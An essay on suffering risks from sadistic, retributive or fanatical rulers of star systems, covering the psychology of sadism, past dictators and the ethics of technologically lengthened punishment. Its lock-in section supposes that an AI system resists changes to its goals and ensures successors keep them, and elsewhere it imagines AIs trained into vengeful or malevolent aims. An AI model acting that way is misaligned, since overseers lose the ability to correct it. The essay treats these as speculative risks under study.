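# The risk that sadistic or retributive actors gain control of star systems

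## What the worry is and the ideas it rests on

If people or artificial agents spread beyond the Solar System, some of those who come to control star systems might want others to suffer, either out of cruelty or because they think the suffering is deserved. Writers on the ethics of the far future treat this as one of several ways space settlement could go very badly. All of this is conjecture, since nobody knows whether anyone will ever reach another star.

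In a simple case of the worry, a ruler some thousands of years from now controls a single star system, many light years from its nearest neighbour. Machines in orbit collect the star's light, and most of the energy goes to food, industry, computing and defence. The ruler sets aside one percent for a prison. The prisoners are people whom the ruler thinks wicked or whose pain the ruler enjoys, and the staff keep them alive so that the punishment can continue. Neither the ruler nor the prisoners age. The neighbours disapprove, but an expedition to stop the ruler would take decades to arrive and might lose.

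Either sadism or retributivism could motivate that prison. Sadism means taking pleasure in others' suffering or wanting it for its own sake. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this suffering is good in itself. A retributive ruler might take no pleasure in the prison and see it as a duty. Most people with retributive feelings accept limits on whom to punish, how severely and for how long, and the danger comes from those who don't.

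### Suffering risks and their kinds

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adopts David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition of a suffering risk (s-risk) as the risk of an event that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Significance is judged against the long-term future as a whole, so an event can be far worse than anything in human history and still not qualify. A prison around one star may well not qualify, since the Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion stars. Sadistic or retributive rulers would pose an s-risk if they held many systems, or if one system could hold an enormous number of victims.

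DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by their cause, following a typology that Tobias Baumann published in 2018. An s-risk is agential if some agent intends the harm, as the ruler does. It is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of something else an agent wants. For instance, a civilization might force vast numbers of computer-based workers to do its calculations without caring what they feel, much as most slaveholders wanted labour and gave no moral weight to the people who did it. An s-risk is natural if no agent causes the suffering, as when animals on distant planets starve and fall ill and nobody who could help them does so.

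The kind of suffering depends on what agents do and want, so identical suffering can be of different kinds. If settlers carry wild animals to a barren planet, the hunger and disease that follow count as incidental, because the settlers brought them about. Agential suffering includes more than cruelty. DiGiovanni also counts conflicts in which two AI systems create suffering as a tactic, although neither wants it for its own sake. The ruler could also be an AI system, since errors in training could leave it with vengeful aims or the aim of increasing suffering.

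### Technology, minds and permanence

The prison would require advanced technology. Technological maturity is a level of control over nature close to the highest that anyone could ever reach. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay that Althaus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists superintelligent AI, advanced spaceflight and nanotechnology among the inventions that a long-lived civilization would probably make before reaching it. The essay is about fanaticism, meaning the combination of dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and readiness to use any means.

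A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. Software is easy to copy, so a ruler with enough computers could create large numbers of prisoners instead of capturing them. As DiGiovanni notes, some theories of consciousness allow that digital minds could suffer, but philosophers dispute this. If digital minds cannot suffer, the ruler has only biological captives, who need food, air and room, so there could be far fewer victims.

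Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become permanent or nearly so. DiGiovanni describes one way AI could cause it. An AI system that judges every plan by its present goals will judge proposed changes to those goals the same way, so it will tend to resist the changes and ensure that its successors pursue the same goals. According to the fanaticism essay, a human dictator could achieve something similar with technology that extends life indefinitely or copies a brain into a computer.

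In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can dictate to the rest. The scenario of a ruler who controls a single star system assumes such a world, because a universal government would presumably either forbid the prison or run it. The fanaticism essay argues from history that we should expect many powers, since the world has nearly always had them, and even at the height of American dominance after the Cold War, North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty and their nuclear programmes. It also cites a forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, which gives a 74% chance that transformative AI will be multipolar. That forecast is about the arrival of one technology, so it is weak evidence for any claim about relations between star systems thousands of years later.

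### How the idea developed

Early writing on space and suffering had little to do with cruelty. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last revised in 2019) describes several ways settlers could unintentionally multiply suffering. They might spread wild animals to other planets, or simulate evolution or whole populations of simple minds for science. Advanced AI might also depend on small programs that resemble the pain processes in animal brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik estimated a roughly 70% chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces, without counting happiness. This is his personal judgement, and others could reasonably choose a very different figure.

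Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013) discussed a story by Ursula K. Le Guin in which the happiness of a whole city, Omelas, depends on the misery of one child in a dark room. Tomasik thought Omelas much better than almost any future in space that we can expect. A separate essay, *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014), dealt with wild animals.

In 2016, Althaus and Gloor identified s-risks as a separate problem. According to DiGiovanni, they pointed out that far less effort went into preventing them than into preventing human extinction, and that avoiding the worst futures might be easier than achieving a very good one.

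Cruelty became the central concern when Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, asked what people with strongly elevated dark traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism) could do with advanced technology. They imagined a dictator like Hitler or Stalin, with an obedient superhuman AI and his mind uploaded to a computer, taking control of Earth and eventually the observable universe, leaving nobody to keep his sadism in check. They acknowledged that such scenarios are necessarily speculative.

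In a forum post that preceded the 2026 essay, Althaus suggested that fanatics might be more worrying than sadists. A fanatic may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone who doesn't share the ideology as a wrongdoer. The fanaticism essay develops this idea at length. According to that essay, fanatics seem less likely to establish a universal dictatorship than to disappear completely. In an intermediate outcome, they would permanently hold a small part of the reachable universe, perhaps 1%, while other powers held the rest. The ruler with one star system is a smaller-scale example of this outcome.

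Althaus contributed to the works of 2016, 2020 and 2026, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, hosts the pieces by Tomasik, DiGiovanni, and Althaus and Baumann. These works are therefore better read as one line of thought that a small circle has developed over fifteen years than as independent confirmation of each other.

### Why intended harm might come to matter most

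Tomasik worried about harmful side effects, but the later essays focus on intended harm because of a claim about technology. The fanaticism essay acknowledges that intended harm does not dominate today, since most deaths come from old age, infectious disease, accidents and starvation. But almost everybody wants to be rid of these harms, and technology helps people get rid of them. Deaths from infection and hunger have fallen dramatically since 1800. If the trend continues until technological maturity, the future will depend less on disease, accident and scarcity and more on what powerful agents want. On this view, intended harm plausibly becomes the main source of future harm.

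Althaus added in a forum comment that much of today's politics is about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. With great abundance, those questions would lose their urgency, and the remaining disagreements may be about ultimate values, where fanatics leave little room for compromise.

Factory farming is a hard test for the claim. By DiGiovanni's figures, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer, but customers want cheap meat, and crowding animals together is a cheap way to produce it. This suffering grew as technology advanced, while deaths from infection fell.

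The historical data in the fanaticism essay can show which motives drive mass killing, but they cannot show whether intended harm outweighs side effects, because they leave side effects out. The essay's list of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 covers only intentional mass killings of people. It omits factory farming, which the essay calls arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. It also omits the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, with about 30 million deaths, and the famines in British India, with 25 to 30 million, which it excludes on the ground that nobody engineered them.

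Part of the trouble is that "intended" is ambiguous. According to a footnote in the essay, its category of deliberate harm may include the systematic killing of animals, even where the harm is incidental in the sense explained above. If intended harm means all harm that people knowingly cause, factory farming fits the prediction well, because powerful agents got what they wanted and animals suffered as a result. If it means only harm that somebody wants for its own sake, factory farming is a counterexample. Indifference is also a fact about what agents value, so a world in which values decide everything could still be full of suffering that nobody wanted.

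A better defence of the claim is that people can accept substitutes when suffering is only a side effect of what they want. Someone who wants meat can accept meat grown without an animal, once it is good and cheap enough, and DiGiovanni mentions that cultivated meat, dairy and eggs may end the demand for animal products. But a ruler who wants prisoners to suffer would not accept a prison without suffering. Progress therefore tends to reduce suffering that is a side effect, while leaving the cruel aim unchanged or making it easier to carry out.

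How much the side effects shrink, though, depends on how easily they can be avoided. Nobody knows whether engineers could design digital workers that feel little or no pain. If it is easy, DiGiovanni expects them to do it by default, but if it is costly, some owners will not bother. Scientific simulations pose a similar difficulty, because removing the suffering from a simulated ecosystem could make it less accurate.

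The weaker claim that survives the test is that intended harm will probably make up a larger share of suffering at technological maturity than it does now. Whether it would make up most suffering is an open question, and DiGiovanni, who takes agential s-risks seriously, still thinks any given agent is unlikely to have the goal of causing suffering. The worry about cruel rulers is compatible with this, because it requires the harm they do to be very large, whether or not other suffering is large too.

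### The argument in five premises

The case for taking such rulers seriously comes down to five claims:

1. Some people want others to suffer, for pleasure or as punishment, and future people or artificial agents could want the same.
2. Those who hold such values can gain power over settlements in space.
3. A small share of the available territory and energy is enough for great harm.
4. Distance makes such rulers hard to stop once they have established themselves.
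5. Neither reflection nor bargaining reliably removes the aim. A ruler who knew more and thought longer might still want the prison, and might refuse every price that others offered for closing it.

Each of these ideas could be false even if the others are true. Cruel people might be common but never rule a settlement. Digital minds might be unable to suffer, in which case a small share of a star's energy would support comparatively few victims. Attack might take fewer resources than defence in space, so that neighbours could shut down the prison. A ruler who is safe from attack might still release the prisoners in exchange for something they wanted more.

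Not every version of the worry needs all five ideas. Althaus and Baumann imagined a universal dictator who holds everything, so their version doesn't depend on how much harm a small share can do or how far away the neighbours are. But it requires one person to defeat every rival first. The ruler of a single system would have much less to conquer, but would have to survive among others.

DiGiovanni gives two general reasons for thinking s-risks very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards other goals. The argument for the worry also needs all five of its premises to hold, which can be unlikely even if each one looks plausible. For example, if each premise has an even chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five hold is 1 in 32, or about 3%. These odds are only an illustration, and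 nobody has measured the real ones, but a 3% chance of suffering on this scale would still be a serious risk.

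## Sadism and other malevolent traits

A ruler who keeps prisoners in pain for enjoyment would be an unusual person, but psychologists have found milder forms of sadism in ordinary people. They usually study it together with three related traits and call the four the dark tetrad. Althaus and Baumann define the other three roughly as follows:

- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration and little empathy.
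- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with antisocial behaviour and a lack of guilt.

All four traits are matters of degree. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy an opponent's minor embarrassment, but very few enjoy watching torture. People with strong dark traits can also hold sincere moral beliefs. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how such traits might affect the long-term future, mentions that Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described slaughterhouses at dinner to put his colleagues off meat.

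### Who wants the suffering itself

People can cause terrible suffering as a means to an end, because they don't care about it, or because they want it for its own sake, as sadists do. A torturer who wants to know where a prisoner's allies are hiding uses suffering as a means. If a drug would make the prisoner talk without pain, the torturer could use it and lose nothing. A ruler who exports grain during a famine to pay for machinery, and doesn't care how many peasants starve, is callous. If a foreign charity offered to feed them for free, he would have no reason to refuse. A ruler who attends executions because he enjoys the victims' agony wants the suffering itself, so a painless method would take away what he enjoys.

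Revenge resembles sadism in that someone who wants a murderer to suffer won't accept a painless substitute. But the wish depends on a belief about what the murderer did, and it should disappear if someone else turns out to be guilty. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* counts vengeful people as sadists because it defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, whether or not the sadist enjoys it or thinks the victim deserves it. That definition makes sense in a study of future suffering, since the victims suffer either way. Distinguishing sadism from revenge is still useful because sadists and avengers stop for different reasons. A sadist may get bored, while an avenger stops after deciding that the punishment is enough, which may never happen.

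The same essay distinguishes sadism from spite, the wish to keep others from getting what they want. A purely spiteful person would be content to wreck a rival's plans even if the rival never found out, whereas a sadist would want the rival to know and to suffer.

Callousness attracts less attention than cruelty, but it can do as much damage. Diao (2024), in *Reimagining malevolence*, compares callous people to those born unable to feel physical pain, who have to learn by other means not to bite their tongues. Callous people are similarly unmoved by a frightened face, so they get no automatic warning against hurting others. Diao's example is Reinhard Heydrich, the SS general who, at the Wannsee Conference, set out the plan to murder Europe's Jews. Diao knows of no story in which Heydrich enjoyed cruelty or sought revenge, even on those who dismissed him from the navy or investigated his ancestry,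 but this may only be because fewer people have written about him. If this portrait is right, one of the main organizers of the Holocaust wanted his victims dead and did not care whether they suffered.

### Measuring sadism

The Assessment of Sadistic Personality, a questionnaire by Plouffe and colleagues, asks people to rate nine statements on a five-point scale, including "I have made fun of people so that they know I am in control." According to *Personality factors and pandemic-related behaviors*, it covers a propensity for subjugating others, pleasure-seeking and lack of empathy. *Dark tetrad personality traits also play a role in bullying victimization* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 for the original version and 0.75 for a Spanish one. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related items and has a maximum of 1. Both values are respectable, but consistent answers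 don't show that the items measure sadism. Someone who mocks others to stay in control is using cruelty as a means, and could agree with the statement about making fun of people without enjoying anyone's distress.

*Bringing Light Into the Dark*, a study of fire-setting, divides sadism into verbal, physical and vicarious forms. Vicarious sadism is the enjoyment of violence that other people commit, for example in films or sport. A fan of violent films and a person who likes hurting others could therefore both get raised sadism scores.

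Questionnaires depend on what people will admit, so Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for sadism in behaviour. They proposed that some people outside prisons and clinics enjoy milder forms of cruelty, and called this everyday sadism. In their best-known task, as *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* describes it, an experimenter tells participants to shred bugs in an electric coffee grinder. The participants don't know that the grinder is fake and the bugs are unharmed. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* reports that Buckels and her colleagues found sadists more likely than non-sadists to enjoy killing the insects and to act aggressively towards innocent people. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* adds that everyday sadists in the laboratory will accept a disadvantage to themselves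 to put a live bug in the grinder.

The willingness to pay is the most telling result, because it suggests that the act is rewarding in itself. But choosing to kill insects is limited evidence that someone would hurt people. They might choose the grinder out of curiosity or because bugs don't disgust them, and few people think that a bug suffers as a prisoner does.

*Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which participants had to begin by grinding either one bug or five. Those who started with five showed more favourable changes in mood. The review takes this as support for the idea that repeated cruelty can wear down a person's resistance until they come to enjoy it. If so, a torturer who starts out wanting information could become a sadist. But the participants might also have talked themselves into feeling better about what they had already done.

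*Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that people with higher sadism scores were in a better mood after playing either a violent or a nonviolent game. The violent game made a difference only for negative mood, with sadists feeling less bad after playing it.

Sadism scores also predict willingness to do harm better than they predict pleasure at it. For *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* (2025), nearly 400 people read descriptions of harmful acts and reported how they felt about them and whether they would do something similar. Everyday sadism's correlation with positive feelings was 0.13 for emotional harm and 0.22 for harm in general, while its correlation with willingness was 0.37 and 0.44. Sadism scores therefore accounted for between 2% and 5% of the variation in pleasure and between 14% and 19% of the variation in willingness. A separate measure of affective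 sadism, which concerns the feeling itself, predicted pleasure better. Once the researchers controlled for it, everyday sadism no longer predicted pleasure at emotional harm. The ordinary scales may therefore measure a readiness to hurt people at least as much as a desire for their pain.

A physiological measure would not depend on honest answers, but it would also have difficulty distinguishing enjoyment from indifference. Everyday sadists have a blunted startle response, according to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*. They might startle less while viewing upsetting pictures because they enjoy them, or because they are indifferent to them, as any callous person would be.

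### One dark factor, and how common it is

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. Moshagen and colleagues (2018) proposed that this is because the traits share a common core, the dark factor or D. People high in D tend to pursue their own interests at other people's expense, or even harm others for the sake of it, and hold beliefs that justify doing so. Psychologists infer general intelligence in a similar way, from the fact that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others.

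According to Diao, D covers psychopathy and sadism almost completely but narcissism only in part. Later analysis divided D into callousness, deceitfulness, entitlement, sadism and vindictiveness. Of these, sadism and vindictiveness resemble each other, but callousness has little in common with either, so a high D score doesn't show whether someone wants others to suffer or just doesn't mind. Diao also reports that attempts to distinguish sadism from psychopathy have mostly failed. However, *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* cites a study in which sadism predicted antisocial behaviour independently of the other three dark traits, which is why psychologists added sadism to the group. Both findings could be right, since a scale can overlap heavily with another and still add some information.

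*What is malevolence?* reports results from the largest public set of answers to a D questionnaire, which covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two. Almost 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. The essay acknowledges that perhaps 4% of respondents were not serious, but suggests that more people hide such wishes than invent them.

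However, the 17% figure is weak evidence of sadism. The statement is about "some people", and a respondent may well have been thinking of an abusive parent or a war criminal. In a 2021 German household survey, just over 12% agreed that they take revenge after a serious wrong. Much of the apparent sadism in the larger survey could be the same vindictiveness.

Estimates of how common psychopathy and narcissism are depend heavily on the criteria researchers use. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults, estimated that 4.5% of the general population have psychopathy, but only 1.2% do on a stricter checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour. In a survey of 43,093 Americans, 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if the diagnosis required one symptom to cause problems in their lives, and 1.0% did if it required every symptom to do so. Neither diagnosis requires taking pleasure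 in other people's suffering. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would enjoy watching an execution, or of how many would arrange one.

### Do malevolent people win power?

Althaus and Baumann argue that people with strong dark traits often gain power, that they do unusual harm once they have it, and that advanced technology would remove the limits that have so far contained them.

Proposed examples of malevolent people in power include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. These cases show that such people sometimes gain power, but not that their traits helped them. The studies in *What is malevolence?* are more informative, although each has problems. The rate of psychopathy was 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, nearly three times the general rate. Those groups included managers and executives, but also advertising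 and procurement workers, many of whom have little power over anyone. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of D, but politicians differ from students in age and many other ways. A longitudinal study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

Little of the evidence linking malevolent traits to power concerns sadism. Narcissists have an obvious reason to seek power, since it brings admiration, and Machiavellians have the patience and cunning to get it. Sadists have less need of high office, because they can also satisfy their desire to hurt people as prison guards or violent husbands. One study linked narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism to a desire for power, but the link was strongest for narcissism and psychopathy. Earlier research connected sadism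 with dominance and status-seeking, though its overlap with the other traits may explain the connection. Impulsivity can keep psychopaths from gaining power, since impulsive psychopaths are more likely than other people to end up in prison or homeless. Callous people with good self-control are therefore the greater concern, but psychologists know less about them because much of the research on psychopathy uses prisoners.

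Colleagues and voters may not notice such people in time. In a study of 91 leaders of organizations, the leaders' self-reported psychopathy scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with their subordinates' ratings of them. Some leaders may have lied about themselves, so the low correlation does not by itself show that subordinates misjudged them. Experienced politicians also misjudge each other. Truman said he thought that Stalin would stand by his agreements, although Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that politicians sometimes say such things to keep an alliance together.

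In a revolution or a lawless state, people who are reluctant to betray or kill their rivals are at a disadvantage, so the ruthless are more likely to gain power. Under a hereditary monarchy or a lottery, by contrast, leaders would be no more malevolent on average than everyone else. How often sadists would rule in space therefore also depends on how settlements choose their rulers, which nobody can know now.

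### What the dictators show

Biographical evidence suggests that several of the worst dictators enjoyed cruelty. Hitler ordered that the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944 be hanged with piano wire and that the hangings be filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler "loved the film" and had it shown again and again. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered his victims' loved ones to watch. Mao, according to a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, enjoyed watching torture and imitated what the victims went through.

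The sources for these stories may be biased. Speer had strong reasons to distance himself from Hitler after the war, and Chang and Halliday's book is very hostile to Mao. Althaus and Baumann accept that judgments about the personalities of dead people are uncertain. They also say that hindsight biases historians, who look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and tend to overlook them in leaders who did good. For example, biographers might describe a popular president who enjoyed humiliating his staff as demanding.

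To estimate how much personality matters, we would need to know how many malevolent rulers did little damage and how many decent ones presided over atrocities. Althaus and Baumann cite some contrasting cases of autocrats, such as Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius, who pursued relatively beneficial policies. But we can't use these men's benevolence to explain how they ruled if their rule is our only evidence that they were benevolent.

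Comparing leaders of the same state is fairer. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. But personality isn't the only difference, since they inherited an industrial power long after its revolution. Power also tends to corrupt, so a dictator remembered as a sadist may not have started out as one.

Even if all the stories are true, a taste for cruelty may not have caused most of the deaths. Althaus and Baumann count the Great Leap Forward among the atrocities in which Mao was directly involved, but a ruler's willingness to export grain without caring who starves explains a famine better than pleasure in watching torture does. Similarly, the Holocaust had much more to do with what Hitler and his followers believed about Jews than with his enjoyment of a film. Althaus and Baumann themselves think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect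 on history than individuals' personalities.

Another argument is that personality and ideology work together. Several studies have found that people with dark traits are more drawn to extremism and political violence, and a leader can make an existing ideology crueller, as Stalin and Mao did. Psychopathy is also a strong predictor of homicide, so it would be odd if similar traits played no part in killing on a larger scale. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a contributing role for callousness and aggression more than for sadism.

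### What technology would change

Hitler, Stalin and Mao needed large numbers of soldiers, police and guards, any of whom might refuse an order or plot against them. They could kill each victim only once. They were also mortal, and within three years of Stalin's death Khrushchev was denouncing him to the Communist Party. Advanced technology might remove all these limits by providing obedient machines, digital victims and a life without ageing.

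Althaus and Baumann also describe less direct dangers. Malevolent people take more risks, so they might ignore warning signs while developing powerful AI. They are also more willing to make threats and probably less interested in peaceful bargaining, which makes conflicts more likely to escalate. AI systems might also develop something like malevolence if it proved useful in training.

This is the most speculative of the three steps and depends least on the disputes over the dead. If someone with the tastes of the ruler at the executions had such technology and nobody to stop him, he could clearly hurt more people than any past tyrant, and for much longer. But how much suffering he created would also depend on how much he wanted to cause, which the technology would not increase.

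### Why most sadists would not want suffering on a cosmic scale

Most people with dark traits want things for themselves, such as money, status, sex or obedience, and a ruler of a whole planet could have as much of these as he liked. A comment under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to inflict extreme and eternal suffering. He may kill millions to take power, but he gains nothing by torturing rivals he has already defeated.

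Even a real sadist may be satisfied with relatively few victims. As far as psychologists have studied it, sadistic pleasure comes from causing or watching someone's pain, and nobody can watch a billion prisoners. If Speer was right, Hitler repeatedly enjoyed a single set of executions by replaying the film. A sadistic ruler might keep a few hundred victims in a dungeon, which would be horrible but no worse in scale than what many states have already done. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether powerful sadists would want to create suffering that they couldn't observe. The answer matters a great deal because almost all the suffering in a cosmic catastrophe would go unobserved.

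Some sadists would prefer not to be sadists. In a 2023 study, people with strong dark traits disliked those traits less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint for likeability. Future technology might let such people change themselves. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus writes that some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could, though he doesn't know how many. Others endorse their urges and see empathy as weakness. Dictators may be among this second group, since political psychologists describe many tyrants as malignant narcissists, who by definition are not troubled by their own sadism.

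There are two replies to the idea that sadists are easy to satisfy. The first is that sadism may be addictive, so that a ruler would need ever more victims or ever worse pain. Psychologists have suggested this, but apparently nobody has studied it directly, and the finding that people who had ground five bugs were in a better mood is weak evidence for it. The second is that some sadists may care whether victims actually suffer, not only about the experience of watching. According to *What is malevolence?*, experiments suggest that it matters to sadists whether the victim is really in pain, so actors or convincing fakes might not satisfy them. But this doesn't show that sadists want victims they will never see.

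*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* proposes a research programme on this risk, but grants that by default it seems very unlikely that any agent would ever create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. The evidence from psychology gives no reason to disagree.

The objection is much weaker against the smaller claim that at least one of many settlements would be ruled by a sadist who tortured people for as long as he lived. Suppose there were 1,000 rulers and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being a committed sadist. The chance of at least one would then be about 63%. Nobody knows the real odds, but the claim requires only one such ruler, however decent or idle the others are. For his cruelty to reach a cosmic scale, he would have to value suffering that he never witnessed. A wish to watch people suffer gives him no reason to do so, but a belief that they deserve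 to suffer might, because a punishment can seem just even when nobody is watching.

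## Retributive and fanatical ideologies

Retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, is far more respectable than sadism. Research cited in the fanaticism essay suggests that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, and retribution is a main aim of courts in Britain and elsewhere. A ruler who tortured people in the belief that they deserved it would take a common moral idea much further than most of its supporters would accept.

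### The case for retributivism

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *The future of punishment* (2014), describes retribution as responding to a crime by imposing a deprivation on the criminal in proportion to the crime's seriousness. The criminal must deserve the penalty. Pure retribution has no further purpose. A judge who jails a burglar to deter other burglars, or a council that makes vandals clean up their graffiti, is acting for the sake of consequences. Most real punishments combine retribution with aims of this kind.

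Suppose the police could prevent many murders by framing an innocent man and having him jailed for life. Roache points out that even people who think punishment should aim at good consequences would rarely accept this. The obvious explanation is that the man doesn't deserve it, so desert seems to matter even to people who reject retributivism. But the example shows only that it is wrong to punish the innocent, and someone could accept that while denying that a guilty person's suffering is good in itself.

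Another argument for retribution is that punishing a thief to deter others uses him as a means to an end, while punishing him for what he did respects him as a rational person who is answerable for his choices. This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but a court could do that by condemning the act and taking away the thief's liberty. It isn't obvious why respect would require pain. In some recent theories of retribution, the purpose of punishment is to express censure, which also leaves open how much suffering is necessary.

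Roache also mentions that victims' families might take revenge themselves if the state never satisfied their desire for retribution. That may be true, but it is an argument from consequences, so it supports retributive courts more than retributivism. Critics of retributivism object that inflicting pain that helps nobody only adds to the total pain. Althaus and his co-authors reject retributivism because they consider it cruel and think nobody has the kind of free will needed to ultimately deserve anything. Roache is undecided, though she doesn't think retribution is the only legitimate purpose of punishment.

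Even if retributivism is correct, it doesn't justify unlimited punishment, because proportionality sets a maximum as well as a minimum. If a court tortures a shoplifter, nearly all of his suffering is undeserved, and a consistent retributivist has to object to it. Proportionality also rules out endless punishment for any crime of finite seriousness, since even a man who murdered a million people would eventually have suffered as much as his victims did.

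The principle of proportionality doesn't specify how serious each crime is. A ruler who believes that insulting God is infinitely wicked may sincerely conclude that endless punishment fits the crime, in which case the principle would not protect his prisoners.

### Technology that lengthens a sentence

Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old boy in Britain, died in 2012 after months in which his mother and stepfather beat him, starved him and held him under water. A court gave each of them a life sentence with a minimum of thirty years. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), a blog post written the day they were sentenced, Roache called the sentences almost laughably inadequate and asked how technology could make such punishments more severe.

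If doctors could stop ageing, a life sentence might last several hundred years. If engineers could upload a criminal's mind to a computer and run it a million times faster than a brain, the criminal could experience a 1,000-year sentence in less than nine hours. Prisons could also use research on time perception to make an ordinary sentence feel longer. For example, time seems to pass more slowly when people are afraid. Prisons now have a reason to keep prisoners fairly content, because unhappy prisoners are dangerous to staff, but replacing the guards with robots could remove that reason.

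Roache developed these ideas with Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. In an interview that Gizmodo excerpted, a journalist asked the three whether it would be wrong to make someone who had tortured and murdered a child experience a 1,000-year sentence by altering their brain. Many readers thought the group was recommending such punishments. *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a reply on the same blog, referred to Roache's "approbation" of the technology. Roache answered that she endorsed none of the methods and wanted philosophers to assess them before anyone could use them.

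The case is hard because many people believe both that the penalty should match the crime and that punishment should not be inhumane. If the first belief is right, rules against inhumane treatment prevent courts from giving child torturers what they deserve. Roache suspects that somebody will eventually argue for technology that makes punishment harsher but supposedly not inhumane.

One reader of the original post answered convincingly that nobody needs new technology to make criminals suffer as much as their victims, because whips and racks already exist. Britain doesn't use them because most people there think it wrong for the state to inflict such suffering, even on those who have inflicted it. They have therefore already given up the idea that punishment must match the crime, and thirty years in prison is a severe penalty even if it doesn't. Roache replied that there may be some room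 between today's harshest sentences and inhumane treatment. There may be, but 1,000 years of hard labour is too harsh to fall within it.

Extending prisoners' lives so that they serve longer sentences does not always make their punishment worse, and could benefit them. Many American prisoners on death row appeal to have their sentences changed to life imprisonment, which suggests that they prefer decades in prison to death. A digital prison could remove this benefit by controlling everything prisoners experience, but making every day worse than being dead would be torture.

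Uploading also raises a problem about guilt. Roache doubts that philosophers will ever settle whether uploading moves a person into a computer or only makes a copy. If it makes a copy, the court would be punishing a new mind that remembers the murder but did not exist when it happened. A careful retributivist would then have to spare the copy, but a ruler who only wanted someone punished might not.

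Very long punishments could also come about by accident. Another reader pointed out that some people are already serving sentences long enough to amount to life imprisonment. If life extension became a basic right, these prisoners would live to serve every year, although no judge had intended that. Until now, death has prevented 1,000-year punishments, so nobody has needed a moral principle against them. With these technologies, the only limit on a sentence would be what the people in charge thought was right.

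### The limits that hold retribution back

Fanatical retributivism drops the usual limits on who is guilty, how severe the penalty is and how long it lasts. Because these factors multiply, removing several limits is much worse than removing one. Suppose a settlement of ten million people jails one person in a thousand for ten years each. That is 10,000 prisoners and 100,000 years of imprisonment. If the rulers decide that one person in ten is guilty, the total rises to ten million years. If they also raise the sentence to 1,000 years, it rises to a billion. This increase would occur even if prison conditions stayed the same, and torture would make each year far worse.

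Severe punishment alone is compatible with fairly normal government. Courts in many countries once burned people alive or had them hanged, drawn and quartered, choosing these methods because they were agonizing. But the courts condemned a limited number of people, and the victims soon died.

Expanding who counts as guilty has done more damage. In a toast in 1937, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the state by deeds or even by thoughts, along with their families. No ordinary theory of desert holds that a relative who has done nothing wrong deserves punishment. Islamic State killed other Muslims whom it considered insufficiently pious. It could claim to be punishing a real offence, though others disputed that it was one.

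It is less clear how much of this violence was retributive. Althaus et al. point out that torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison Tuol Sleng often seemed to exceed what interrogation, deterrence or control required, and infer that the torturers also wanted to punish. That is plausible, but sadistic guards or officials competing to look loyal could produce the same excess. Stalin's secret police tortured people until they confessed to invented crimes, which suggests that the regime wanted a show of guilt at least as much as it wanted guilty people to suffer.

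### What makes someone a fanatic

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by three characteristics, which they call the fanatical triad:

- Dogmatic certainty is complete confidence in an authority that cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a leader or a party. A slogan of the Khmer Rouge held that their organization could not make mistakes.
- Manichean tribalism is the division of humanity into a good group that deserves total devotion and an evil group that deserves hatred. The evil group often includes people who disagree with only part of the ideology.
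- Unconstrained violence is a willingness to use any means, because victory will bring about a perfect world and defeat would be a catastrophe.

Each is a matter of degree. Most people are somewhat overconfident and favour their own group, but few are extreme in all three ways.

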